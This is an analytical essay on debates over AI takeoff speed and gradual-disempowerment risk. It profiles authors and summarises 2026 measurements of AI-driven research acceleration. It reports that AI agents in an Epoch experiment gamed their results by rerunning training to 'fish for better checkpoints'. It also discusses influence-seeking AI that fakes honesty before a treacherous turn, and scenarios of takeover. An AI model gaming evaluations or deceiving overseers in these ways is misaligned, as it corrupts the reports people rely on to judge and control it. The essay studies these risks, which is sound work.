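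In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the model behind the scenario had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, according to the company blog Apolo. The speed-up of AI research, among other things, had come more slowly than they expected.

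Nine months later, however, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) He based this judgment on a new assessment of Anthropic by METR.

### What AI was doing for AI research in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence yet on the feedback that these models describe. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain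 this, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim very well. Measures of people's output can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

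Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as its earlier best sustained rate, and Anthropic had just said it might reach that threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

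Other tests show how much AI still couldn't do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to carry out an entire research project. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on AI chips. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of the human method's gain, and only 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training.

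Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training scored higher but still didn't match its result, which suggests that carrying out the idea was hard, as well as coming up with it. The experiment covered only one discovery, so it can't show how the agents would do on others. Owen and Bye also note that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

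METR found a similar weakness in its own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) reported that models kept improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding. But when METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America covered some of the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

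These results are more compatible than they seem. By the formula above, research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, and AI could do that while failing at the half that needs judgement. This is roughly what Christiano predicted when he said AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. Davidson's model describes the same stage. It is still unclear how long the other half will take, and Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that he never denied there would be weaker systems, only that they would give much warning.

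The growth in task lengths also looks continuous. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's estimates of the longest tasks that leading models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. They rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by spring 2026. This growth was very fast, but each year's figure through 2025 was eight to ten times the one before, so no single year stands far above the trend.

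### Was there a shift after 2018?

Published arguments shifted toward continuous takeoff after 2018. Before then, the most detailed case was Bostrom's for a fast takeoff, and afterwards researchers who wrote about takeoff had to answer Christiano and AI Impacts. It is much less certain that people changed their minds. Hanson, Grace and Christiano had all expressed doubts about fast takeoff earlier, Yudkowsky held to his view, and at least one reader began with no view. The gradualists may also have gained ground partly because their opponents went quiet. One critic of Christiano's essay admitted in a forum discussion to having planned a point-by-point reply and never written it.

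Belief in continuous progress has mostly lasted, but belief in a long takeoff has not. Part of the apparent reversal in 2026 was about when AGI will arrive rather than how long takeoff will last. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that useful AI agents were a decade away, then changed his mind within two months after trying new ones. AGI could arrive sooner and still be followed by a long takeoff. But Davidson, Forethought and *AI 2027* do address the length of takeoff, which they put at about a year to a few years.

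The two measures from 2018 could now give opposite results. If AI research keeps accelerating smoothly and the world economy doubles within a single year before it has ever doubled in four, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, but AI Impacts might find no discontinuity. Developers would have had weaker systems to learn from, which addresses one of Bostrom's worries, but they would have had little time to use what they learned, and a lead of a few months could again matter a great deal. So a researcher who accepted in 2018 that progress would be continuous could, in 2026, still have had many of the old reasons to fear a single winner.

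| Date | Work | Length of takeoff | Sudden jump? | Shift toward continuous takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Hours to a few years | Yes | Not yet |
| 2008 | Hanson | Decades | No | Already held a gradual view |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Probably less than decades | Possible, and important to the argument | Not yet |
| 2018 | Christiano, *Takeoff Speeds* | Probably years | Probably not | Begins in print |
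| 2018 | AI Impacts | No estimate | Unlikely | Begins in print |
| 2019 | Drexler | No fixed length | No single system to make one | Continues |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano | Possibly hours or days | Yes | Rejected |
| 2023 | Davidson | About four years, from 20 per cent of jobs to superhuman AI | No, by assumption | Continuity lasts, with a short takeoff |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Under a year from automated coding to superintelligence | No single leap, but very steep progress | Continuity mostly lasts, with a very short takeoff |
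| 2025 | Davidson and Houlden | Probably over three years of progress in less than one | Not required | Continuity lasts, with rapid progress |
| 2026 | METR | No estimate; progress at Anthropic about twice as fast | None found | Consistent with continuous but accelerating progress |

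## Who wrote the stories of failure without a single takeover, and when did they join the field?

The newer stories of AI catastrophe should have come mostly from insiders if the takeoff explanation is right, and mostly from newcomers if the composition explanation is right. We can test this by checking who wrote the main works.

Nine works from 2018 to 2025 cover the main ideas. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) listed four sources of catastrophe, only one of which was misaligned AI. In 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot published an article on structural risk, and Christiano published *What failure looks like*, in which humans gradually lose influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, in 2020. Critch told the story of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks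 Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, and Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) described catastrophes that build up from many smaller harms. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment in 2025.

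The list excludes work on AI-enabled coups because a coup is a single takeover. The list is also incomplete. Kasirzadeh mentions several other papers from 2022 and 2023 whose authors do not necessarily think of AI catastrophe as one decisive event, and adding them could change the results.

Several of the ideas are also older than the nine works, which developed them and brought them to more people's attention. Bostrom had written about arms races by 2005. Dafoe's agenda cites a model that Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published in 2013, of a race in which AI developers neglect safety. Critch's post cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on disasters in tightly coupled systems.

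### When the authors started

An insider, as defined earlier, is someone with a documented record of work on AI risk before 2018. A dated publication, talk, job or research workshop on the subject counts as a record. A private interest in AI does not count, and neither does a career in machine learning or political science. An author without an established starting date counts as neither an insider nor a newcomer.

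Five of the thirteen authors have a starting date firm enough to use.

| Author | Earliest record of work on AI risk | Training | Institution at the time of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2014 or earlier | Mathematics, computer science | OpenAI |
| Russell | 2010 (a textbook passage), 2015 (research priorities) | Computer science | University of California, Berkeley |
| Critch | September 2015 | Mathematics | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley |
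| Dafoe | 2016 | Political science | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| Zwetsloot | 2018 | International relations, political science | Georgetown University; Future of Humanity Institute |

Christiano was involved early. MIRI (2017) lists him with Yudkowsky among those who attended its first research workshop, and by 2014 he was debating Bostrom's argument in Grace's reading group. His formal career would suggest he joined later than he did. According to Filan (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, lists his subjects as mathematics and computer science.

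Critch joined MIRI as its fifth research fellow, according to MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015). He had already worked as a trader at Jane Street and helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which belonged to the same circle as MIRI, so he knew that circle well before 2015. But the Center's workshops taught decision-making rather than AI safety, so his record in AI safety starts with MIRI.

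Russell was an established computer scientist long before he worked on AI risk, but he counts as an insider whether that work is dated from 2010 or 2015. Kasirzadeh cites a passage from the 2010 edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Russell and Norvig credit the scenario to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In 2015 Russell published a set of research priorities for beneficial AI with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark.

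Before 2016, Dafoe studied peace among great powers as a professor at Yale, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that AlphaGo's success at Go in 2016 prompted him to contact Bostrom, and that they began to collaborate. He finished the first draft of his agenda in July 2017.

Zwetsloot is the hardest to classify as a newcomer or an insider. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says he studied international relations at Oxford and political science at Yale, and previously worked as a policy analyst at OpenAI. The Org's *Remco Zwetsloot*, an entry in an online staff directory, dates that job to 2018, which makes him a newcomer. But Dafoe had been working on his agenda since 2017, and he thanks Zwetsloot in it for his help. If Zwetsloot helped with the early drafts, he counts as an insider by a few months.

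The other eight authors are Krueger, Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud. The date of a publication or a job shows only that someone had joined the field by then. Hendrycks, for example, had written about existential risk with Mantas Mazeika by 2022, but he may have begun years earlier. Counting these eight as newcomers would assume the answer to the question of when they joined.

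### What the count shows

| Year | Work | Insiders | Newcomers | Undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dafoe, research agenda | Dafoe | – | – |
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structural risk | Dafoe | Zwetsloot (lead) | – |
| 2019 | Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Christiano | – | – |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger, ARCHES | Critch (lead) | – | Krueger |
| 2021 | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | Critch | – | – |
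| 2023 | Critch and Russell, taxonomy of risks | Critch (lead), Russell | – | – |
| 2023 | Hendrycks, natural selection | – | – | Hendrycks |
| 2024 | Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | – | – | Kasirzadeh |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues, gradual disempowerment | – | – | Kulveit (lead), Douglas, Ammann, Turan, Krueger, Duvenaud |

Insiders led five of the nine works and a newcomer led one. The other three had lead authors whose dates of joining the field are unknown. Dafoe, an insider, co-wrote the work that Zwetsloot led, so at least six of the nine had an insider as an author.

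The five insider-led works support the takeoff explanation less than they appear to, because only three people led them and Critch led three of the five. If we count each lead author once, there are three insiders, one newcomer and three undated authors. Among all thirteen authors, there are four insiders, one newcomer and eight undated, so the number of insiders could be anywhere from four to twelve.

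The order of names can also mislead. Critch comes before both Krueger and Russell alphabetically, so he may be listed first for that reason and not because he contributed most. Zwetsloot is listed before Dafoe, against alphabetical order, which is better evidence that he led.

We know when every lead author up to 2021 joined the field, and when only one of the four from 2023 onwards did. Insiders clearly had a large part in starting the turn to these stories, but we can't tell from the count whether they had a much smaller part in continuing it.

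The result also depends heavily on the dividing year. Each cell below gives the number of insiders, newcomers and undated authors, in that order. The works column classifies each work by its lead author.

| Insiders have a record before … | Works | Lead authors | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 / 5 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 8 |
| 2016 | 4 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 8 |
| 2018 | 5 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 1 / 8 |
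| 2019 | 6 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 8 |

If the dividing year is 2015, Christiano is the only insider among the lead authors, and newcomers led five works. Russell counts as an insider in that row because of the textbook passage. Critch joined the field nine months too late to count as an insider, but dating his entry from his time at the Center for Applied Rationality would make him one and move three works back to the insiders' column.

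The 2016 row is the most revealing because its cutoff separates the authors by training. The dated insiders, Christiano, Russell and Critch, trained in mathematics or computer science, while the dated newcomers, Dafoe and Zwetsloot, trained in the study of politics. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris he thought AI strategy had grown about two years later than AI safety because AI researchers were the first to see the problem, while social scientists and policymakers were further away from it. That probably explains the split. The composition explanation looks much stronger when the cutoff falls between the two groups' arrivals than when it falls after both. Only the cutoff differs between the two rows, so a conclusion that holds in just one of them is weak.

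The 2018 cutoff also makes the earliest writers more likely to count as insiders, because people rarely publish an influential agenda within months of entering a field. Someone who started in January 2018 would have had little time to write one by that August, when Dafoe released the first full version of his. By 2025 a newcomer could have had seven years of experience. So we should expect the share of insiders to fall over time even if newcomers had no special interest in these dangers.

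For the same reason, a high share of newcomers in the later works would not by itself support the composition explanation. Suppose 80 per cent of the people working on AI safety in 2025 had started in 2018 or later. Six authors picked at random would include about five newcomers, whatever they wrote about. A better test would compare the later works with papers on misalignment from the same years. If newcomers wrote 80 per cent of those as well, their share of the work on gradual disempowerment would show only that the field had grown.

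### Careers that don't fit the categories

Wiblin introduces Duvenaud as a computer science professor at the University of Toronto who used to lead the team at Anthropic that tests models for misalignment. If Duvenaud first worked on AI risk after 2017, the rule would make him a newcomer despite his seniority in machine learning. He has also broadened his focus since joining the field. He says he worked at Anthropic on the more familiar danger of losing control of an AI system, and he is still very worried about it, but he now thinks gradual disempowerment gets even less attention relative to its importance. A count of starting dates would attribute his part in the 2025 paper to new people entering the field and miss this change in his focus.

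Critch's 2021 post raises a different difficulty, because its author list leaves out a social scientist who contributed to it. Critch is the only author, so the post counts as purely an insider's work, but he credits the social scientist Thomas Krendl Gilbert with comments, "interdisciplinary feedback" and input on the post's central concept, the robust agent-agnostic process. Critch also says he had recently learned of a related idea in sociology, where a "field" is a social space in which the surrounding structure explains what people do. He may have sought out a social scientist because he already worried about competition, or conversations with social scientists may have made him take it more seriously.

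Influence also ran from insiders to social scientists. In his agenda, Dafoe warns of "value erosion from competition", in which people must keep giving up what they value to stay competitive. He credits the clear statement of that risk to Dewey, who had written the 2015 research priorities with Russell and Tegmark, though it sounds like a political scientist's contribution. He also thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman, along with several political scientists, including Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal. The agenda came out of conversations between the two groups, and readers can't tell from its title page which group supplied each idea.

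Dafoe is the hardest person to classify. He counts as an insider by the date he joined the field, but he already had many of his concerns by then. As an undergraduate he read Ray Kurzweil's predictions about intelligent machines and thought they were too optimistic about the social effects. He later wrote a master's thesis on whether technology determines how societies develop. One of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers wanted to preserve their social order but could not hold out against foreign military pressure. He then moved to political science and studied war between great powers. He kept following AI, and used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat people at Go.

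Dafoe opened a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference by arguing that researchers should study the largest wars because, though rare, they account for most of the expected deaths. He applied the same reasoning to AI. He also linked AI safety to international competition, saying that if enough testing could make a system safe, the main danger might be a race that left developers no time for it. His career fits the composition explanation well, since he brought an older interest in war and competition into a field with other priorities. The rule still counts him as an insider, because he joined the field about two years before the cutoff.

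An author's starting date shows only whether they were around to help set the field's earlier priorities. Someone who began in 2014 might have expected a sudden takeoff and later dropped the idea, or might never have believed it. Christiano is an insider under every cutoff in the table, but he was already questioning Bostrom's account in 2014. A newcomer might also have read *Superintelligence* as a student in 2018, accepted its argument, spent three years on misalignment, and then turned to gradual disempowerment because progress looked continuous. That history would support the takeoff explanation of why priorities changed, but the count would include them as a newcomer.

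## Did gradual-takeoff beliefs lead these authors to their stories?

The authors' reasons for their stories are a better test of the takeoff explanation than their starting dates. The strongest support would come from an insider who wrote a new story because they had stopped expecting a sudden jump. An author who had always expected gradual progress and built a story on it would be weaker support. An author who thinks their story holds at any takeoff speed would be evidence against the explanation. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit have all written enough about takeoff to compare their reasons.

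### Christiano kept misalignment at the centre

*What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI failure in two parts. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like the stereotype of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But you can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether you have succeeded. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to make measurable goals much easier to reach while other goals lagged behind. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might eventually do this by suppressing complaints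 and hiding the force's failures. Investors might own increasingly valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are influencing the world.

For a while, people could notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for humans to reason about, and they would have to hand that job to AI as well. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

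In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing good work would help it gain influence. Testing systems for honesty might only teach them to look honest. Influence-seeking systems could be useful for years, until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack set off a chain of failures too large for people to recover from. The systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems in many institutions. Kulveit and colleagues later cited Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but a reader pointed out that this scenario ends that way. Christiano's scenario doesn't include a sudden jump in what AI can do, but people could still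 lose control suddenly.

His story was also about misalignment. He called these the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the stereotype, but the basic problems would be essentially the same and would occur inside one AI lab. He thought a faster takeoff would make them worse, but he was scared even if there were several years to prepare.

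The first part of Christiano's story is partly structural, because institutions already favour whatever they can measure and countries that slow down lose out to competitors. But he said these forces would amplify a failure of alignment. His gradualism explains why his story has many systems and no single takeover. He had been questioning Bostrom's account since at least 2014, so the story doesn't mark a change of mind. His case counts against the takeoff explanation because believing in a gradual takeoff did not lead him to put another danger ahead of misalignment.

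### Critch's production web

Critch moved much further from misalignment. In the main version of his production web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build software that assists managers, and the managers find it can do nearly all of their work, including settling staff conflicts. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so more of them automate. The most automated companies make deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, construction and utilities, others have robots that can build almost anything, and together they can operate without outside companies. One then develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

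Nobody has told these companies to harm anyone. Their goal is roughly to maximise production, but their real goals are encoded in opaque networks of parameters that developers trained on whatever worked in business. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or appeasing it. Lawsuits are difficult because the law focuses on harm to consumers, who are enjoying plenty of cheap goods. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to live.

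Critch then retold the story with different actors taking the steps. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. Humanity dies out in every version, which is why Critch blamed the competitive pressure to produce rather than any particular company or system. He thought that making each AI system care about human survival would help, but that people would arguably also need to reduce the pressure. One reader objected that the economy in the story is too efficient, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation.

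The story also has a fast version, in which a company releases bargaining software on the first day. By day 150, organisations run by this software have deals with almost every major company. Early in the second year, some of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

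Critch wrote that such processes can arise "irrespective of the speed" of the agents involved, and asked readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology takes off. This is strong evidence that a belief in slow takeoff was not his reason for telling the story. The reason he gave was that these dangers were neglected. He thought researchers in the humanities and social sciences were finding most of them, and few technical researchers working on existential risk were studying them. Many other computer scientists studied group behaviour, for example by training many AI agents together, but they had little contact with the people who worried about extinction. Critch's reason is closer to the composition explanation, because it concerns who was working on what.

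Beliefs about takeoff may still have mattered indirectly. Someone certain that one AI would seize the world within days would expect no production web to form, since companies would have no time to compete. But Critch's own case counts against the takeoff explanation. The idea of such an economy is older than the published shift to continuous takeoff. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the 2016 term "ascended economy", which describes a network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard their values. He also cites Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements. Yudkowsky understood such traps while expecting a fast takeoff, though he didn't make them his main concern about AI.

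### Kulveit's case for continuity

The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He compares a true step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Kulveit thinks AI development will have intermediate points, as the slope does. Like Garfinkel, he expects developers to learn from weaker systems, including some that are bad at deceiving people, so they would probably have more than one try at alignment.

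Kulveit calls continuity "a crux for strategy" because people who disagree about it will favour different plans. Those who expect a jump usually imagine that politics just before it will look much like today's, and they look for a pivotal act, one action that would make the world safe from dangerous AI. Those who expect continuous progress think that politics, international relations and ordinary life will become strange well before anyone builds a superintelligence, so they pay more attention to the forces that shape society. On the continuous view, Kulveit says, many familiar stories of doom become less likely and "different ones take their place". In one of his examples, people align individual human-level systems almost perfectly, yet humans end up completely powerless and with no idea what is going on.

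Three years later, Kulveit was lead author on a paper about that outcome. By then he had already stated a belief about takeoff, said that it changed which failures were likely, and described the new kind of failure. His record fits the takeoff explanation better than anyone else's.

Kulveit writes that he came to see continuity as the source of many disagreements over the years, but he does not say that he ever expected a jump himself. He also suspects that intuitions about continuity come from how people learned to do mathematics, and that new evidence rarely shifts them. His example is Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had made little progress in persuading each other. If he is right, few people already in the field would have changed their minds, and the continuous view could have spread mainly because people who already held it joined. His essay still supports a link between takeoff beliefs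 and stories.

Continuous progress also has to be slow enough for people to respond. One commenter asked Kulveit what practical difference continuity would make if an AI still went from the level of a small child to superintelligence within 24 hours. He answered that developers could still choose to stop near human level, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had taught them to be careful. The commenter expected the transition to take a year or two, and thought that competition would prevent a pause and leave too little time to solve hard safety problems. Someone who shares that expectation can accept continuous progress and still think that one misaligned system is the main danger.

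### How humans could gradually lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues base their 2025 argument on the idea that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Even if AI improves only incrementally, it could remove that need by outcompeting humans in nearly every role.

Companies need workers and have to pay them, which gives workers bargaining power. People also influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages, their bargaining power and their influence as customers.

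Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful a culture could become and still survive. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also keep the economy running, beliefs that harm humans would no longer tend to disappear for this reason. People might, for instance, come to regard any human role in decisions as a waste of time.

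States need their citizens to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, so citizens can put pressure on their governments. That pressure weakens once AI companies supply the revenue and AI does the work. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws, explain them to politicians and apply them.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Suppose a government tries to protect jobs by limiting automation. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on lobbying and persuading voters that the limits are holding the country back. If the government gives in, the companies earn more and have more to spend next time. A public that might have objected now gets most of its information and companionship from AI, and has less income to support an opposition.

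This argument depends on a gradual takeoff more than the production web does. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one of its authors described it as largely an argument about what would happen during a sustained period of technological unemployment, and accepted that evidence of faster change would be a good objection to the scenario's plausibility. But this doesn't show that a belief in gradual progress led anyone to write the story. In another reply, an author gave a different reason for being interested in gradual disempowerment, which adds to the older worry about takeover. They said it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does.

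David Duvenaud, another of the authors, argues in Wiblin's interview that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that stories of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. People who expect a fast takeoff would also accept that assumption, so it can't explain why only some people tell gradual stories.

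### Would AI that serves its users be enough?

People who agree that progress will be continuous still disagree about whether single-single alignment, in which one AI system does what one person wants, would prevent these failures.

In response to the production web, Christiano asked why the companies' AI systems would pursue production until everybody died if they were aligned with their shareholders. He argued that an aligned system would foresee the danger, warn its owner and help the owners reach an agreement with one another. He therefore read the story as one about misaligned systems. Critch answered that he thought of alignment as a matter of degree, while Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. Companies might improve alignment a good deal, Critch argued, and still choose a slightly less aligned system because it made them more competitive.

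The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar objection to the 2025 paper. He expected people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to choose something else if the answer was that all humans would lose power. He thought this wouldn't require unusual wisdom or a global agreement, since shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power. Greenblatt worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else, but he didn't see how those few would then lose it too, provided that the systems were aligned with them at little extra cost.

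Kulveit thought this exaggerated how much control leaders have. A prime minister or chief executive partly serves the institution they nominally run, and can lose the job by ignoring its interests. He expected AI systems to serve institutions more than any individual, since institutions will develop and use most of them. He imagined a citizen asking an AI for advice about humanity's declining influence. The AI replies that the government needs massive reform. It then offers mental health advice, explaining that it can't help with anything that might destabilise the state because other government-aligned systems are watching it.

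Kulveit also doubted that a person's wishes form a consistent goal that an AI could serve. People want to know the truth but also want to keep comforting beliefs, and they want a safe future but would rather not give anything up for it today. An AI that helps such a person has to decide which wishes count, and its advice may then change what the person wants. Kulveit thought that if this happened repeatedly, people's values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He recalled discussing this with Christiano years earlier and finding that it was one of their real disagreements. He conceded that existing AI systems sometimes handled such conflicts surprisingly sensibly, so humanity might get lucky.

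Another commenter described how obedient AI could fail a whole society. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American rules obstructed testing. Suppose half of the officials responsible had asked an AI how to get tests approved, and the other half had asked how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment. Every AI could have done what its user asked, and testing might still have been illegal.

Christiano had argued elsewhere that if people care little about the long-term future, unaligned AI may gain influence over it at their expense, but only once. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of all resources and devotes everything to gaining influence over the future, while humans control 99 per cent and devote only a tenth of it. The AI would end up with

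1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent

of the influence. This is much more than its original share, but humans would still have most of it. A commenter on the 2025 paper suggested applying the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice from AI. Their influence would shrink, but people who listened would keep theirs.

A defender of the paper offered a harsher model, in which two groups of humans and AI compete. Group A lets its AI do whatever will make the group most powerful by the end of the week, while group B insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, A wins, but its humans have given up control. Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive. He thought the central disagreement was whether keeping humans in charge puts a group at a one-time or a permanent disadvantage.

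Permanently slower growth reduces a group's share far more over time than a one-time loss. Suppose groups A and B start out equal. If B loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47 per cent of the total. If B instead grows by 20 per cent a year and A by 25 per cent, B's share drops to about 11 per cent after 50 years and below 2 per cent after a century. Nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of the permanent reduction in growth, if there is one.

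Beliefs about takeoff may influence whether someone thinks aligned AI would prevent these failures, but they don't settle the question. One commenter suggested that Kulveit's side expects AI abilities to develop unevenly. On this view, companies might have AI that excels at business before anyone has AI that can foresee slow damage to society, so an aligned AI could fail to warn people in time. But Christiano also expected continuous progress, and he still thought AI aligned with its users would do most of what was needed to prevent the failures Critch described. He and Kulveit disagree much more about institutions and human values than about takeoff.

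### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, whose work on takeoff and coups appeared earlier, thinks the paper's conclusion about the economy doesn't follow from its argument. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he agrees that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own shares, land and machines. He argues that if AI systems can't own property, all income will go to human owners. If they did earn wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners could also use AI to invest their money. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but to stay in human hands.

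Davidson was similarly unconvinced about culture and the state. AI might produce most culture, but humans with money would choose what to consume, and others would copy those who were visibly doing well. He also couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would all lose power if they had truthful, aligned advisers. There are few of them, and each would have a strong reason to cooperate. He guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

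Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that investors might fail to own the right assets while technology is transforming the economy. Someone answering on his behalf added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, whereas people who live entirely on investments can't. He also doubted that formal ownership would continue to bring real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter thought this example helped the other side, because English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

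Kulveit argued that whoever produces culture also shapes what consumers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power. These accounts, he said, influence right-wing debate in the United States and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson responded that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. Human ownership helps only if the owners care about the culture's effects. The person answering for Kulveit expected the owners to be companies competing to produce the most effective clickbait.

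Davidson also tried to build a better version of the argument. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't try to seize power, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People adopt beliefs that justify using them and avoid AI systems that would tell them uncomfortable truths. Eventually, AI diverts more than 99 per cent of resources to purposes that no human values. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale. For one thing, the misalignment would have to last for years while millions of AI researchers, thinking over a hundred times as fast as humans, worked on fixing it.

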